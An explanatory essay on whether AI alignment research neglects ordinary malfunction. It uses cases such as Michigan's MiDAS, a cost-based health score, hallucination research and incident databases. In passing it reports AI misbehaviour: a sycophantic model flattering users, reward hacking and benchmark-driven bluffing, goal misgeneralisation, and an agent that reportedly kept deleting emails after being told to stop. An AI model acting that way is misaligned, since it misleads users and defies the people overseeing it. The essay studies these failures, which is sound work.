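# Does AI Alignment Neglect Plain Malfunction? Incident Records, Threat Models and Functionality-First Auditing

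## The charge that AI safety assumes the systems work

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users actually have. Much of this research starts from the worry that capable systems could pursue other goals. Some critics, many of them fairness and accountability researchers, say that researchers with this worry take for granted that the systems work. According to these critics, the AI systems that governments, hospitals and companies already use often cannot perform their intended tasks, and they harm people by failing at those tasks rather than by successfully pursuing the wrong goal. If the critics are right, alignment research may be focused on the less common kind of failure.

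### A fraud detector and a health score

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MIDAS), to process claims and detect fraud. In *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette (2018) reports that the number of people suspected of fraud then grew fivefold. He also reports that MIDAS based some findings on missing or corrupt data, that it accused some people who had never received benefits, and that many findings took effect without any employee reviewing them. The state charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed sum and could then seize wages and tax refunds. Brian Russell, whose story opens Raji, Kumar and colleagues' *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

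Accounts differ on how many people MIDAS wronged. Raji and colleagues write of more than 20,000 falsely flagged cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gave an error rate of 93%, which people still quote, but it came from a check of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The better guide is the complete review, which the State of Michigan announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had begun and an investigator had then handled. The reversals of computer-only findings come to about 34,000, which is probably the source of the common figure of 34,000 wronged people, although one person could have several cases. By the agency's account, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to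 but had not meant to cheat. MIDAS had therefore often flagged a real overpayment but wrongly classed it as fraud, which was the basis for the penalty.

In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system (Carr, 2024). Only about 3,000 people share in it. When the state announced the deal, it explained that the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the class to people who first lost money to the agency on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

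The second system did its task well. American health systems use commercial risk scores to select patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The score's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict what patients would cost. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients, so a cost forecast makes them look healthier than they are. At the 97th percentile of the score, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients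 who got the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score was a sound forecast of cost. A later paper, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, notes that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. An engineer who checked only whether the software did what its developers had asked would have passed it.

### What the terms mean

A system malfunctions, as MIDAS did, when it does not do its intended task reliably, whether because of error, fragility or bad data, or because the task is impossible. A system has a wrong objective (goal misspecification), as the health score did, when it competently does what people built, trained or told it to do, but that is not what they wanted.

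Designers can also state the right objective and still get a system that pursues another one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. When the two no longer coincided, it still headed for the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that the system remains competent throughout. That competence distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a malfunction, such as an agent merely blundering when conditions change.

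The distinction matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by using one model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to evaluate them. Making predictions more accurate is the natural fix for a malfunction, but if the evaluating model is biased, it does harm by making the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Something close to it happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered people,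 validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before launch, the company's tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the launch.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, such as fraud using letters written by a chatbot. A threat model describes how a harm would occur, including what fails, through which steps, and with what result. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. One incident can have many victims. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of these reports, lists the whole MIDAS affair as a single entry, number 373, on its *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency* page.

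### The functionality assumption

In a paper presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in June 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argue that debate about the harms of AI rests on an unstated premise, that the systems work as claimed. They call this the functionality assumption. People who sell AI can be expected to make it, so Raji and colleagues were more struck to find it among the critics.

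Raji and colleagues draw on Lee Vinsel, whom Vice describes as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype", which they gloss as criticism that both needs hype and feeds on it. Such critics accept the seller's claims about what a product can do, but call it terrifying instead of wonderful. Vinsel's example is disinformation research that credits recommendation algorithms with the power to steer purchases and votes. The product of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of one such scare, turned out to be little better than chance at matching people to personality scores. Vice, which admits to a fondness for the genre, has extended the term to fears that a general AI will kill everyone.

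Criti-hype is worth watching for, but the label describes where a belief came from and whom it helps, and a warning that flatters the vendor can still be correct. Raji and colleagues therefore need more than the label, so they go through several areas of AI policy to show where people assume that the systems work.

For ethics guidelines, the charge rests on an earlier review of the field, which found few documents that mention that AI might not work as advertised. Their discussions of preventing harm are mostly about malicious users. Sections on trust cover how to get the public to trust AI, and seldom how to make it deserve trust. Only one guideline in the review proposed ensuring that AI meets public expectations.

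Fairness researchers often look for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the model was accurate before anyone adjusted it. One early technique removes a model's disparate effect on a group while keeping the order in which it ranks people, which makes sense only if the order was right to begin with. Audits of hiring software likewise concentrate on the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A program that selected candidates at random would tend to pass this test, yet auditors rarely check whether the software can tell a good candidate from a bad one.

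Raji and colleagues concede that explainability is a more mixed case. Engineers want to see inside a model to debug it, and a person contesting a decision may well want to show that the model got it wrong. But some proposals for a legal right to explanation aim to tell people how to improve their chances next time, and that advice is useless if the model's decisions have no sound basis. The paper also names exceptions. American guidelines for AI in medical devices strongly emphasize performance, and the European Union's draft AI Act, as it stood in 2022, required performance checks before a product reached the market.

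OpenAI provided some later evidence in its 2025 account of the flattering model. It wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It had used tests for hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods as fact, more to track progress than to block launches. This is nearly the pattern that Raji and colleagues had found in the guidelines, even though OpenAI was well placed to know how its product fails. OpenAI promised to count hallucination and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch from then on.

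### The argument against alignment research

In a short passage on alignment in their 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues argue that fear of misspecified objectives presumes an industry that can get AI systems to carry out any objective it can state clearly, so that the main difficulty left is choosing the objective. The industry they documented could not reliably get a computer to tell fraud from an honest mistake. For anyone who thinks AI will be dangerous because it works too well, they write, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

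This charge attributes more to alignment researchers than they need to believe. The health score did harm because it predicted the wrong thing, and it only had to be good at forecasting bills. Alignment researchers also don't assume that stating an objective clearly is enough. The coin-collecting agent was given a correct objective but learned a different one, and Shah and colleagues state in the subtitle of their paper, published a few months after the critique, that correct specifications are not enough. Alignment researchers' worry does require a system competent enough to reach some goal, whether or not its designers intended that goal. Alignment work therefore does assume functionality, but in a narrower sense than the critics describe, and whether that assumption holds has to be checked for each system.

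Whether AI systems work also has to be reassessed as they change. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of an autonomous agent extremely premature, and thought it uncontroversial that such a thing was far off. As of late 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and regularly complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They also prove new results in mathematics, often in a form that a computer can check.

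The assumption that AI systems work now holds for much of programming and mathematics. This does not help a claimant whose file is in a system like MIDAS, and the criticism of what agencies and hospitals buy still applies.

### Three questions inside the charge

"Alignment neglects malfunction" sounds like one claim. It contains at least three, and a person could accept any of them without the others.

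The 2022 paper cannot show how many harms come from each kind of failure. Raji and colleagues built their taxonomy from 283 cases selected because the technology failed, so the collection shows that malfunction is common and takes many forms, but not what share of all harm it accounts for. Any count also depends on the unit, since MIDAS could be counted as one incident or as tens of thousands of false findings, and on who classifies the cases. Raji and colleagues list the health score among systems that do not work, but by the definitions above it worked and had the wrong objective.

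The evidence for what safety research covers is in papers, threat models and the tests that companies run before a launch. Searching these only for the word "malfunction" would miss relevant work. Shah and colleagues, for example, class goal misgeneralisation as a kind of robustness failure, and engineers also study systems that break in unfamiliar conditions under the heading of robustness.

It is not necessarily a mistake for research to focus on failures other than the most frequently recorded ones. A nuclear plant may record far more falls from ladders than reactor accidents, and its owners may still be right to spend more on the reactor. Much depends on how severe the rarer failure could become, whether it is growing more common, and who else is dealing with the ordinary kind. Raji and colleagues point out that consumer protection and product liability law already deal with goods that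 fail, and that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". They mean this as a reason to pay more attention to malfunction, but an alignment researcher could take it as a reason to leave malfunction to the regulators, provided they are actually dealing with it.

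## Telling a malfunction from a wrong objective

MIDAS and the health score are easy to tell apart because investigators could examine how each system worked. Most reports of AI harm contain far less detail, so two readers may classify the same report differently. Asking three questions in order resolves many of the doubtful cases and, in the rest, at least shows which fact is missing.

### Three questions

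The first question is whether anyone intended the harm. If someone did, the case is misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, also sorts by intent first. It separates systems built to do harm, such as apps for making fake nude images, from ordinary systems that users turn to harmful ends, because a regulator would have to stop different people in each case. Both count as misuse here. But intent comes in degrees. Some developers never think about a product's consequences, others disregard foreseeable ones, and outsiders can seldom see the internal decisions that would show which happened. Hoffmann treats a harm as unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is workable, but it classifies some reckless harms as accidents.

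If nobody intended the harm, investigators can check whether the system met the target its makers actually gave it. This requires a testable target, such as "predict each patient's medical costs next year", and evidence of performance, such as a review of past decisions. A system that missed its target has usually malfunctioned. The exception is goal misgeneralisation, as with the coin-collecting agent, which missed its target by competently pursuing a different goal. Errors that all point the same way are a possible sign of goal misgeneralisation.

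The next step is to ask whether a version of the system that achieved the same objective every time would still have done the harm. If so, the objective was wrong.

The answers about performance and about the target can vary independently, so there are four outcomes:

| | A perfect version would have avoided the harm | A perfect version would still have done the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system missed its target** | Malfunction | Both: repairing the malfunction leaves harm behind |
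| **The system met its target** | Malfunction that the target allowed | Wrong objective |

The lower left outcome is probably common, though it sounds odd. Suppose a contract asks for a fraud detector that clears 99% of honest claimants, and the vendor delivers one. If it screens a million honest people, it will still accuse 10,000 of them. The detector meets the contract but is too unreliable for its task, so fixing the problem requires both a stricter contract and a better detector.

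### Whose specification?

The procedure depends on knowing what the target was, and there may be several candidates. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a simple case without AI. A water supply normally had enough pressure for fighting fires, and an alarm would sound if the pressure fell, so that staff could provide another supply. Someone shut the water off by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The alarm met its designers' requirement that it detect low pressure, but it failed to show whether water was available, which is what they had wanted to know.

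For a system that learns, another candidate is the training signal, the quantity that training pushes the system to predict or maximise. The health score predicted its signal, next year's medical spending, well but did not meet its stated goal. Obermeyer and colleagues call the signal reasonable because the care programmes aim partly to save money. They note that the Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by cost when it compared the ten most widely used scores.

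Raji and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to define functionality. They considered fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. They considered meeting the vendor's claims, but a vendor can choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected was too broad, because it would turn wider ethical complaints into complaints about performance. They settled on describing functionality by listing the ways a system can lack it.

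A sorting procedure needs a standard to judge each failure against. The sensible default is the quantity developers chose for the system to predict or maximise if it learns, and the written requirement if its rules are hand-written. Whoever does the sorting should also note whether the classification would change if the failure were judged by what the designers wanted. The default will class more failures as wrong objectives than that alternative would.

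### Re-sorting the 2022 taxonomy

Raji and colleagues sort ten types of failure into four groups. The table gives one of their examples of each type and the verdict that the three questions suggest.

| Entry in the taxonomy | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task: conceptually | Inferring criminality from a face | Malfunction |
| Impossible task: practically | Predicting crime from police data | Often a wrong objective |
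| Engineering: design | The voice check on English tests | Often a wrong objective |
| Engineering: implementation | Idaho's Medicaid formula | Malfunction |
| Engineering: missing safety features | A smoke alarm that a stray wave could switch off | Malfunction, plus a gap in the requirements |
| Post-deployment: robustness | A search engine that answered a query about seizures with what *not* to do | Malfunction |
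| Post-deployment: adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face detection | Malfunction that someone provoked; misuse if they meant harm |
| Post-deployment: unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police searching with unsuitable photos | Malfunction |
| Communication: falsified or overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that accountants did by hand | Neither on its own |
| Communication: misrepresented capabilities | Amazon's face recognition, as sold to police | Neither on its own |

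Six of the ten entries hold up as malfunctions. This figure counts only the headings, not the cases under each one.

Most wrong objectives fall under two of Raji and colleagues' categories, practically impossible tasks and design failures. They class a task as practically impossible when developers have no data on the thing they care about and use an unsuitable proxy instead. They describe this as a problem of construct validity, which is how closely what a system measures or predicts matches what people care about. Accurate data on where and when crimes happen does not exist, so predictive policing tools learn from recorded crime, which also reflects where police patrol and who reports. A tool could meet its target by forecasting next month's records very well and still send officers back to the same streets for the wrong reason. Even a perfect version would do this. A tool that cannot forecast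 the records has malfunctioned in addition to having the wrong objective.

In their account, design failures include poor choices of what a model should predict and which errors it should avoid most. These are choices of objective. The category also includes choices about input data and processing, which can produce ordinary malfunctions.

Communication failures concern what a seller said, so they fit neither category, but they can change what counts as the specification. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California ran Amazon's Rekognition on photos of members of Congress at the default setting, and the software falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, although its own promotion of the service had used 80% or 85%. Whether Rekognition malfunctioned depends on which of these thresholds is treated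 as the specification.

### Idaho's formula and Britain's voice check

In 2011 Idaho began building a formula to cap Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, the ACLU of Idaho asked how the state set the limits and learned only that the method was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. According to Richard Eppink, the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, the data behind the formula was corrupt, and its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. Appeals were no safeguard because the officials who heard them thought they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results.

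Nothing in this account suggests that anyone meant to hurt the recipients, so the classification depends on whether the formula had the wrong target. A formula can fit corrupt records perfectly and still do harm, so Idaho's would look like a wrong objective if we judged it against its records. We should judge it against the quantity those records were meant to describe. Idaho's formula malfunctioned, because its records misstated that quantity and correct ones would have given a better formula. The health score's cost records were sound, and cleaning them would have changed nothing. Some doubt remains about Idaho, because if the state had given certain people too little in the past, a formula built on flawless records could have carried the shortfall forward.

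The voice check is harder to classify. In 2014 a BBC programme exposed organised cheating in which other people sat English tests for international students in the UK. ETS, the company behind the tests, used voice recognition to look for the same voice on several recordings. Britain's National Audit Office, which Raji and colleagues quote, reported that ETS identified 97% of all UK tests as suspicious, classing 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it had no expertise to check the results and did not at that stage seek an expert opinion on the voice evidence.

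Nobody knows how many of the accused were innocent. Experts on the two sides of the dispute put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between roughly 340 and 10,000 findings were wrong. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the cheating allegation.

The Home Office did intend to remove cheats, but there is no sign that anyone wanted to harm people who had not cheated, which is the harm at issue. Raji and colleagues classify the case as a design failure because catching cheats took priority over protecting the falsely accused, though they admit they can't be sure the software was tuned that way. Hoffmann classifies it as a failure of human oversight, because two ETS employees had to agree before a flagged test became invalid, and they probably deferred to the software.

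The public facts don't establish what ETS wanted the software to do, so a tally should list the case as "undetermined". If ETS wanted software that separates cheats from honest candidates, a tool that flags 97% of tests has malfunctioned, because its flags give reviewers almost no information. If ETS asked for software that misses no cheats and left the sorting to staff, the tool may have done what ETS asked. The fault would then be a wrong objective, since a system could meet it perfectly by flagging everyone. Hoffmann's point about the reviewers holds in both cases, but it explains how the flags led to cancelled visas, and the procedure classifies only what the software did.

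### The health score

The verdict on the health score is much firmer, because Obermeyer and colleagues had access to its inputs, outputs and training target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. So the score did what it was trained to do for both groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, however, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. A perfect forecast of cost would reproduce that gap, so the target was wrong.

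To test the effect of changing only the target, they also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was slightly less accurate at identifying costly patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the total-cost model ranked highest.

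The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept its data and training process but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

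### Chatbots that make things up

When a chatbot makes up facts, it looks like a plain malfunction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training.

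In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical pattern of a huge body of text. To see why this leads to false statements, they consider a simpler job, telling valid statements from erroneous ones. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

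error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the model's miscalibration, the difference between the probability it gives to statements above that threshold and their true frequency. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small too. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many wrong ones. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so whether the model can learn a birthday depends on how often the training text mentions it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had reached a narrower version of this result in *Calibrated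 Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

This shows that the idea of a perfect system is ambiguous. A model that exactly matched the true distribution of error-free text would make no false statements, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of text. The best model anyone can train will make some false statements. For systems with limited knowledge, the useful question is whether a system that did as well as possible *given what it can know* would still cause the harm.

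The objective is clearly wrong in the second stage, when developers refine the model and compare it with rivals on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. When abstaining scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average, so a model that maximizes its score will bluff whenever it doesn't know the answer. This bluffing fits the definition of reward hacking.

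OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the older model first.

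Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than t confident. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. Under that rule, the newer model's SimpleQA results would score −4 per hundred questions and the older model's −51, although the older model might have guessed less if the questions had included the rule.

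A bluff can be a malfunction under a different specification. Under OpenAI's written guidance for its models, for example, admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Some fabrications are malfunctions by any standard. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts one, so a better model fixed the error without any change to the marking. The proof that guessing raises expected scores cannot settle how much everyday fabrication comes from the marking and how much from ignorance, which is an empirical question.

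### How safety engineers draw the line

Engineers had to distinguish broken systems from badly conceived ones long before chatbots existed. The car industry covers the two problems in separate standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which ISO (2022) describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by the "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. The scope of the 2011 edition, since replaced, excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2011).

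Driver-assistance systems made that exclusion a problem, because a working camera can still miss a pedestrian at dusk. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers harm that occurs without a fault, when either the specification or a component's performance is insufficient. It leaves faults to ISO 26262 and excludes cybersecurity threats, but it includes misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, which is roughly where the unsuitable police photos would belong.

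The division between these standards therefore doesn't match the division between malfunction and wrong objective. A broken sensor falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 covers both an intact camera that misses pedestrians and a car whose designers specified the wrong behaviour, although only the camera has malfunctioned in the sense used here. Raji and colleagues borrow the phrase "functional safety" for harm from systems that don't work very well. Many of their cases would fall under ISO 21448 by the car industry's definitions, because nothing in the system had broken.

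Different causes also call for different protection. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. Spare components and regular testing guard against random failures. Systematic failures need diverse equipment and careful management of the whole process, from specification to modification. A second copy of the water-pressure alarm would also have stayed silent, because it would have had the same fault.

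HSE also looked at where control-system failures begin. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses an analysis of incidents unchanged since 1995, and the regulator maintains that its lessons still apply. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the breakdown of primary causes for the 34 incidents:

| Where the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
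| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification was the largest source of incidents, in systems far simpler than any neural network. This makes wrong objectives look like an everyday engineering problem and less like a peculiarity of advanced AI. But 44% of 34 is only about 15 incidents, and an inadequate specification isn't always a wrong objective. According to IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, HSE's heading covers requirements for both what a system should do and how dependably it should do it, known as its safety integrity. If a system failed because its specification had the right function but required too little reliability, the incident would count towards the 44%, although it would be a malfunction.

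### Do the two categories collapse into one?

A sceptic could conclude from this that there is no real difference between a malfunction and a wrong objective. If we judge every system by what its makers wanted, then every unintended harm is a malfunction, including the harm done by the health score. If we judge trained systems by their training data instead, even when the records are corrupt, then Idaho's formula had a wrong objective, because it fits the data it was trained on. On this view, the two terms describe the same kind of failure, a gap between what people wanted and what they got.

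Some researchers already use a single category for AI failures. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm, and it includes weaknesses that attackers exploit. This broad definition suits a study of how software developers guard against all kinds of problems. Hoffmann's "AI failures" also cover errors, malfunctions and biased output, but Hoffmann has a separate category, integration harm, for systems that work as intended in the wrong setting.

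The sceptic is right that a failure can be classified only relative to a specification. Once the specification is fixed, though, the classification is a matter of fact. If the health score was meant to predict costs, for example, the records show that it did.

The stronger reply is that the two kinds of failure need different repairs. Engineers can improve the system and keep its target, or change the target and keep the system, then see which change removes the harm. With the health score, changing the target removed 84% of the excess illness, and a more accurate forecast of cost would have removed none. The other two cases needed no change of target. Idaho needed better records, and DeepSeek needed a better model to count letters. These results don't depend on what anyone calls the failure, and an agency that picks the wrong repair will waste its money.

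More capable systems tend to make fewer errors, so malfunctions at any given task should become rarer as systems improve. But a more capable system with a wrong objective achieves it more reliably. Fabrication again falls between the two, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to bluff, but the same scoring rewards bluffing just as much when it doesn't know the answer.

The sceptic does show that we can't give every case just one label. Fabrication comes partly from ignorance and partly from bad marking, and we can't classify the voice check until we know what ETS asked for. Anyone who counts failures by kind has to state whose specification they used and let a case count as both a malfunction and a wrong objective. Otherwise, the health score can be reclassified, changing the totals, without any new facts about it.

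## What incident databases record and what they miss

Most counts of AI failures draw on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. All three rely mainly on news coverage, so they are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

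### The three collections

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation's practice of archiving accidents and learning from them. His founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), partly credits that practice for an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Anyone may submit a report to the database, and editors review it before publication. But Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. The most active were current or former editors.

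The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. To decide whether an AI system was implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They give all reports about one event the same number and add any later lawsuit or inquiry to the existing entry. The numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

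AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. Anyone can submit entries, and people still curate the database by hand. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that it also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. It can therefore list a vendor's false claim even if the product never harmed anyone by failing.

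The OECD's monitor does not accept submissions yet. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and the monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related groups a day. One language model discards the irrelevant groups, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify each article separately, and the group gets the most common label.

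Hazards make up a large part of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared the databases. Some of these hazards are only discussion of AI. In September 2026, the monitor listed a bank chief executive's warning about AI and an argument over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin.

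| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies entries** | Anyone, but largely editors | Anyone | A news service |
| **Who decides** | Human editors | Human reviewers | Language models |
| **What one entry is** | An event of alleged harm or near harm | An incident or controversy | A group of news articles about an incident or hazard |
| **Size** | Numbered up to 1618 (July 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | About 17,000 incidents and hazards (September 2026) |

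### One entry can be one family or millions of people

The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, regardless of how many people it affected. In Incident 1478, scammers reportedly sent a family in Deltona, Florida, an AI-generated image of their missing dog and asked for money for a vet. In Incident 1585, Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake. In Incident 1546, Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

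Incident databases record events, and what counts as one event depends partly on how journalists reported it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a single operation, but usually to create separate entries if distinct victims or dates are independently documented. A second missing-dog case in Florida therefore has its own entry. The OECD's monitor, by contrast, has one entry for a Taiwanese romance-scam ring with over 20,000 victims.

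The AI Incident Database lets editors file a new event as a "variant" of an existing incident, rather than as a full incident, if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. This keeps the list readable, but the incident count then understates any failure that a popular product repeats. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that even a small chance of fabrication in a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of them.

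The OECD's monitor, by contrast, can count one event several times. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news with each court hearing could therefore get several entries. The software also merges separate events. One entry from September 2026 combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

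The main effect on comparisons between kinds of failure is that systems making decisions about thousands of people look small beside scams with one victim each. This applies to both MIDAS and the health score, so malfunctions and wrong objectives both look smaller relative to misuse.

### Which way the record leans

Because incident databases depend on news coverage, they miss ordinary malfunctions most. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, public interest in AI raises the number of reported incidents, but each failure attracts less coverage as the systems become routine. The paper suggests that the drop in coverage is probably much the stronger effect. For example, a benefits office's hundredth wrong letter is no longer news, even though it harms the recipient as much as the first did.

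The records also depend on what editors choose to search for. In 2026, after reading about election fakes in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press there. About 15 of the 148 entries that the database added from May to July came from Kosovo, and nearly all of those 15 were about synthetic media. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. This one lowered the share of entries about malfunctions and the share about wrong objectives, without any change in how often either occurred.

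Journalists also prefer surprising or controversial events, as Richards and colleagues note, so dull malfunctions are less likely to be reported. A car hitting a parked fire engine is more likely to make the news than a form reader that misplaces a decimal point. So is an agent that appears to pursue the wrong objective, such as one that reportedly kept trying to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta after being told to stop. The database's own rules add to this effect. They normally exclude service outages, failed benchmarks and errors caught in a private draft, and editors look for a consequence "beyond the bare fact of malfunction".

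The difficulty of recording slow harms has the opposite effect, because it mostly hides cases of wrong objectives. A recommendation system that promotes whatever keeps people watching may slightly harm millions of users without producing an event that anyone can date. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the database's own definition of an incident "eventy" and reports that a backlog of problems that didn't fit it built up within two years. The database now files such problems as "issues". The current guide also classes a statistical disparity as an issue if the source identifies no particular events. The health score could still qualify as an incident, since it allocated care to a known group of patients, but a similar finding about an unnamed product might not.

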